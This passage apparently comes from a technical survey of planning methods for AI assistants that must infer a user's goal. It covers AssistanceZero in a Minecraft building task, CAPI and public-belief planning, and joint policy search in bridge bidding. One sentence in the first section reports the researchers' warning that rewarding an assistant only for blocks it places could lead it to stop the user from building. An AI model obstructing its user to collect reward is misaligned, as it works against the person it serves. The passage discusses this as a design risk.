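Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with four versions of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common method that learns a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. Each assistant worked with the same simulated user on 1,000 houses it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | User's building actions |
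|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO, four versions | 0% to 7.2% | 191 to 203 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 27.3% | 158 |

AssistanceZero saved the user 42 actions, and the finished share of the house rose from 70.8% to 79.8%. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it quickly learns to do almost nothing. The best PPO version received points only for blocks it placed itself. The researchers warn that this reward could encourage an assistant to stop the user from building so it can place the blocks instead.

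Turning off the search during the test did not reduce performance, because the policy had learned to imitate the search during training. However, the search ran only 20 simulations per move in the test to keep up with the game, compared with 100 in training, so the result doesn't show whether a longer search would help.

None of these comparisons isolates strategy fusion. PPO also chooses actions based only on what the assistant has observed, so it can't treat the goal as known. Without memory of earlier observations, AssistanceZero's mistakes slightly outweighed its correct blocks. But removing that memory makes the assistant's belief worse, which is a different problem from strategy fusion.

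A direct test would keep AssistanceZero's network but let the simulated assistant see a house drawn from the goal prediction. The difference might be small in this game, because the user reveals more of the house with every block and both players can remove mistakes. The same conditions made determinized planning work well for robot arms.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had 16 people build the same house five times. After a practice round, each person built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a user broke one or two wrong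 ones.

The imitation-trained assistant was probably a weak baseline. It learned first from 10,000 simulated building sessions, then from recordings of only nine sessions in which an expert assisted someone.

### A user who never adapts

AssistanceZero avoids strategy fusion in its search, but it rules out non-locality by assuming that the user's policy is fixed. The simulated user can react to the blocks on the grid but doesn't adapt its strategy to how the assistant tends to act. Once real users notice that the assistant fills in the walls, they might start by marking the corners of a room. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, such a change in the user's policy also changes what the assistant can infer about the goal from each action.

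In the letter example, a planner whose fixed user model came from the worse arrangement would keep proofreading, however long it searched.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the observed agent neither knows about the observer nor reacts to it. The observer moves through a grid, trying to choose informative places to look, to find out where the agent is going. A sensor on a path to both possible destinations reveals little, but a sensor on a path to only one of them is useful even if it detects nothing, because that makes the other destination more likely. The paper's tree search performed about as well as a method designed specifically for the task. Assuming that the agent won't react is reasonable for a hidden observer but less so for an assistant that people use every day.

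### Planning for both partners

A planner can account for non-locality by choosing both partners' policies together. The imaginary coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof does this when the goal is the only private information. *Public-belief planning* extends the idea to teams in which every player knows something the others don't. The coordinator tracks the *public belief*, the probability distribution over all the private information given only what everyone has seen. At each step, it gives every player an instruction for each thing that player might privately know.

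The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every player can run the same calculation and follow their own part of the result. Each player's instructions cover any private information they might have, so everyone can also work out what a player's action reveals about that information.

*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart et al., 2021) applies this approach in a program called CAPI. In one of its test games, a trading game, two players each receive one of 12 items, and each in turn says one of 12 words. Each then privately requests a trade, and they score a point only if both requests match the items they hold. To play perfectly, they need a code that assigns a different word to each item. The first speaker alone has $12^{12}$, or about 9 trillion, possible ways to assign words to items.

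CAPI can't evaluate every possible instruction set, so its neural network outputs word probabilities separately for each item, which requires only 144 numbers for the first speaker. CAPI uses these probabilities to generate a batch of complete instruction sets. It scores each set by its immediate reward and the estimated value of the public beliefs it could lead to, then trains the network toward the highest-scoring one.

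CAPI found an optimal strategy for the trading game in 30 of 32 runs. In a small cooperative version of bridge with more than 50,000 positions, it found one in 18 of 32 runs. Five other learning methods, in which the players did not plan through a shared coordinator, never found an optimal strategy for either game.

But CAPI can't handle even two-player Hanabi. The Bayesian Action Decoder, an earlier program based on public beliefs, can play Hanabi, but its approximations are so rough that it fails to solve some tiny games. SPARTA can also handle Hanabi, by improving an existing blueprint. In the Minecraft game, a complete set of instructions would have to specify a user action for each of the $10^{400}$ houses. The one-round method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac needs far less computation, but works only if a single user action can reveal the goal.

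### Changing two policies at once

Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, start from an existing pair of policies and look for changes that help only if both partners make them. Their method calculates how much each changed decision contributes to the overall score. Let $\sigma$ be the old pair of policies and $\sigma'$ the new one, and let $h$ be a complete situation, including the hidden facts. The contribution of the decision at $h$ is

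$$\rho(h) = P_{\sigma'}(h)\Big[\sum_a \sigma'(a \mid h)\, v_{\sigma}(ha) - v_{\sigma}(h)\Big]$$

where $P_{\sigma'}(h)$ is the probability of reaching $h$ under the new policies, $v_{\sigma}$ is the expected score under the old ones, and $ha$ is the situation after action $a$. The contribution is zero wherever the policy stays the same, and the contributions add up to the exact change in the team's score.

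In the letter example, moving from the worse arrangement to the better one changes three decisions that the team can reach:

| Change | Probability of reaching the decision | Change in score under the old policies | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-users work alone instead of handing over | 0.6 | 8 − 10 | −1.2 |
| B-users hand over instead of working alone | 0.4 | 0 − 2 | −0.8 |
| The assistant translates B-users' letters | 0.4 | 10 − 0 | +4.0 |

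If the users and the assistant both changed, the average would rise by 2 points, from 6.8 to 8.8. If only the users changed, it would fall by 2 points, and if only the assistant changed, it would fall by 6. A search that changes one partner at a time would therefore reject both moves.

In games small enough to list every situation, joint policy search never makes the team worse, because it keeps the old policies if no combination it tries does better. It can still miss the best strategy. In a simplified version of bridge bidding, it raised the average score from 2.60 to 2.74, but the best known score is 2.89.

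Tian and colleagues then applied the method to full bridge bidding, in which partners use bids to describe their hands and agree on a contract. The game has too many situations to list, so the program sampled them, and the guarantee no longer applied. They ran the search in a small fraction of the training games and trained a neural network on the examples it produced.

The resulting program beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. But the cards weren't actually played. A solver that could see all four hands scored each contract, so the contract values still came from determinized planning. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this was slightly unfair to WBridge5, which bids for real play. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (Kita, Koyamada and colleagues, 2024) later reported a better result against WBridge5 with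 a simple combination of existing methods.

Tian and colleagues examined the benefit of joint changes more directly in another experiment. They continued training their original bidding program in several ways, then tested the resulting programs against ten independently trained programs.

| Further training | IMPs per deal |
|---|---|
| Without search | 0.27 |
| Search over one partner's bids, used 1% of the time | 0.37 |
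| Joint search, used 1% of the time | 0.47 |
| Joint search, used 5% of the time | 0.66 |
| Joint search, used 10% of the time | 0.39 |

When the program used both searches equally often, the difference between joint search and searching over one partner's bids was only 0.10 IMPs, and the uncertainty in each score is about 0.11. The difference looks much larger if we compare joint search's best result, 0.66, with 0.37 for one-partner search. The researchers did not report a result for one-partner search at a 5% search rate.

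### Fitting the plan to real people

Public-belief planning and joint policy search assume that one designer controls both partners. A bidding program can give a bid a new meaning because its partner is a copy that receives the same update. An assistant's user receives no such update. The assistant can announce a new rule, but the user has to read, believe and remember it.

Designers can instead make the program follow conventions that people already know. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020), a new bidding program used Standard American Yellow Card, an established human system. A human expert played the same 32 deals with this program and with WBridge5 as partner, and scored 0.97 IMPs more per deal with the new program. The standard error was 0.76, so the difference could easily be chance. The expert noticed that the new program tended to bid simply and directly, which still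 works if the partners interpret a bid slightly differently.

When no written convention exists, a model trained on human behavior can take its place. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and used them to compare eight models of the user. The table includes four of them. Its second column shows how poorly each one predicted what people did when building alone, so lower numbers are better.

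| User model | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer trained with PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward maximizer trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The reward maximizers built far too quickly and predicted people's actions badly. Imitation alone predicted them well but built too slowly, probably because small errors added up. The last model, which combines imitation with search using the method of Jacob and colleagues, came close to people on both measures.

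The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models and paired it with all eight as simulated users. Assistants trained with the imitation-and-search models generally did best, and those trained with reward maximizers did worst. This test favored imitation, since six of the eight simulated users were based on it. The human study included only one of these assistants, so it can't show how much the choice of user model affects results with real people.

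A human-like model still doesn't solve non-locality. When the best imitation-and-search model plans its own actions, it assumes the assistant will do nothing. Its imitation component learned partly from people who had an assistant, but that assistant was a human expert, and people may treat an AI assistant differently.

Designers could record people using each new assistant and retrain the user model on the records. But Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues note that improving one partner at a time can end in an equilibrium arbitrarily far from the best one. In the letter example, every new assistant trained on records of people using a proofreading assistant would also proofread, unless the designers ran a trial in which they told some users in advance that the assistant now translates.
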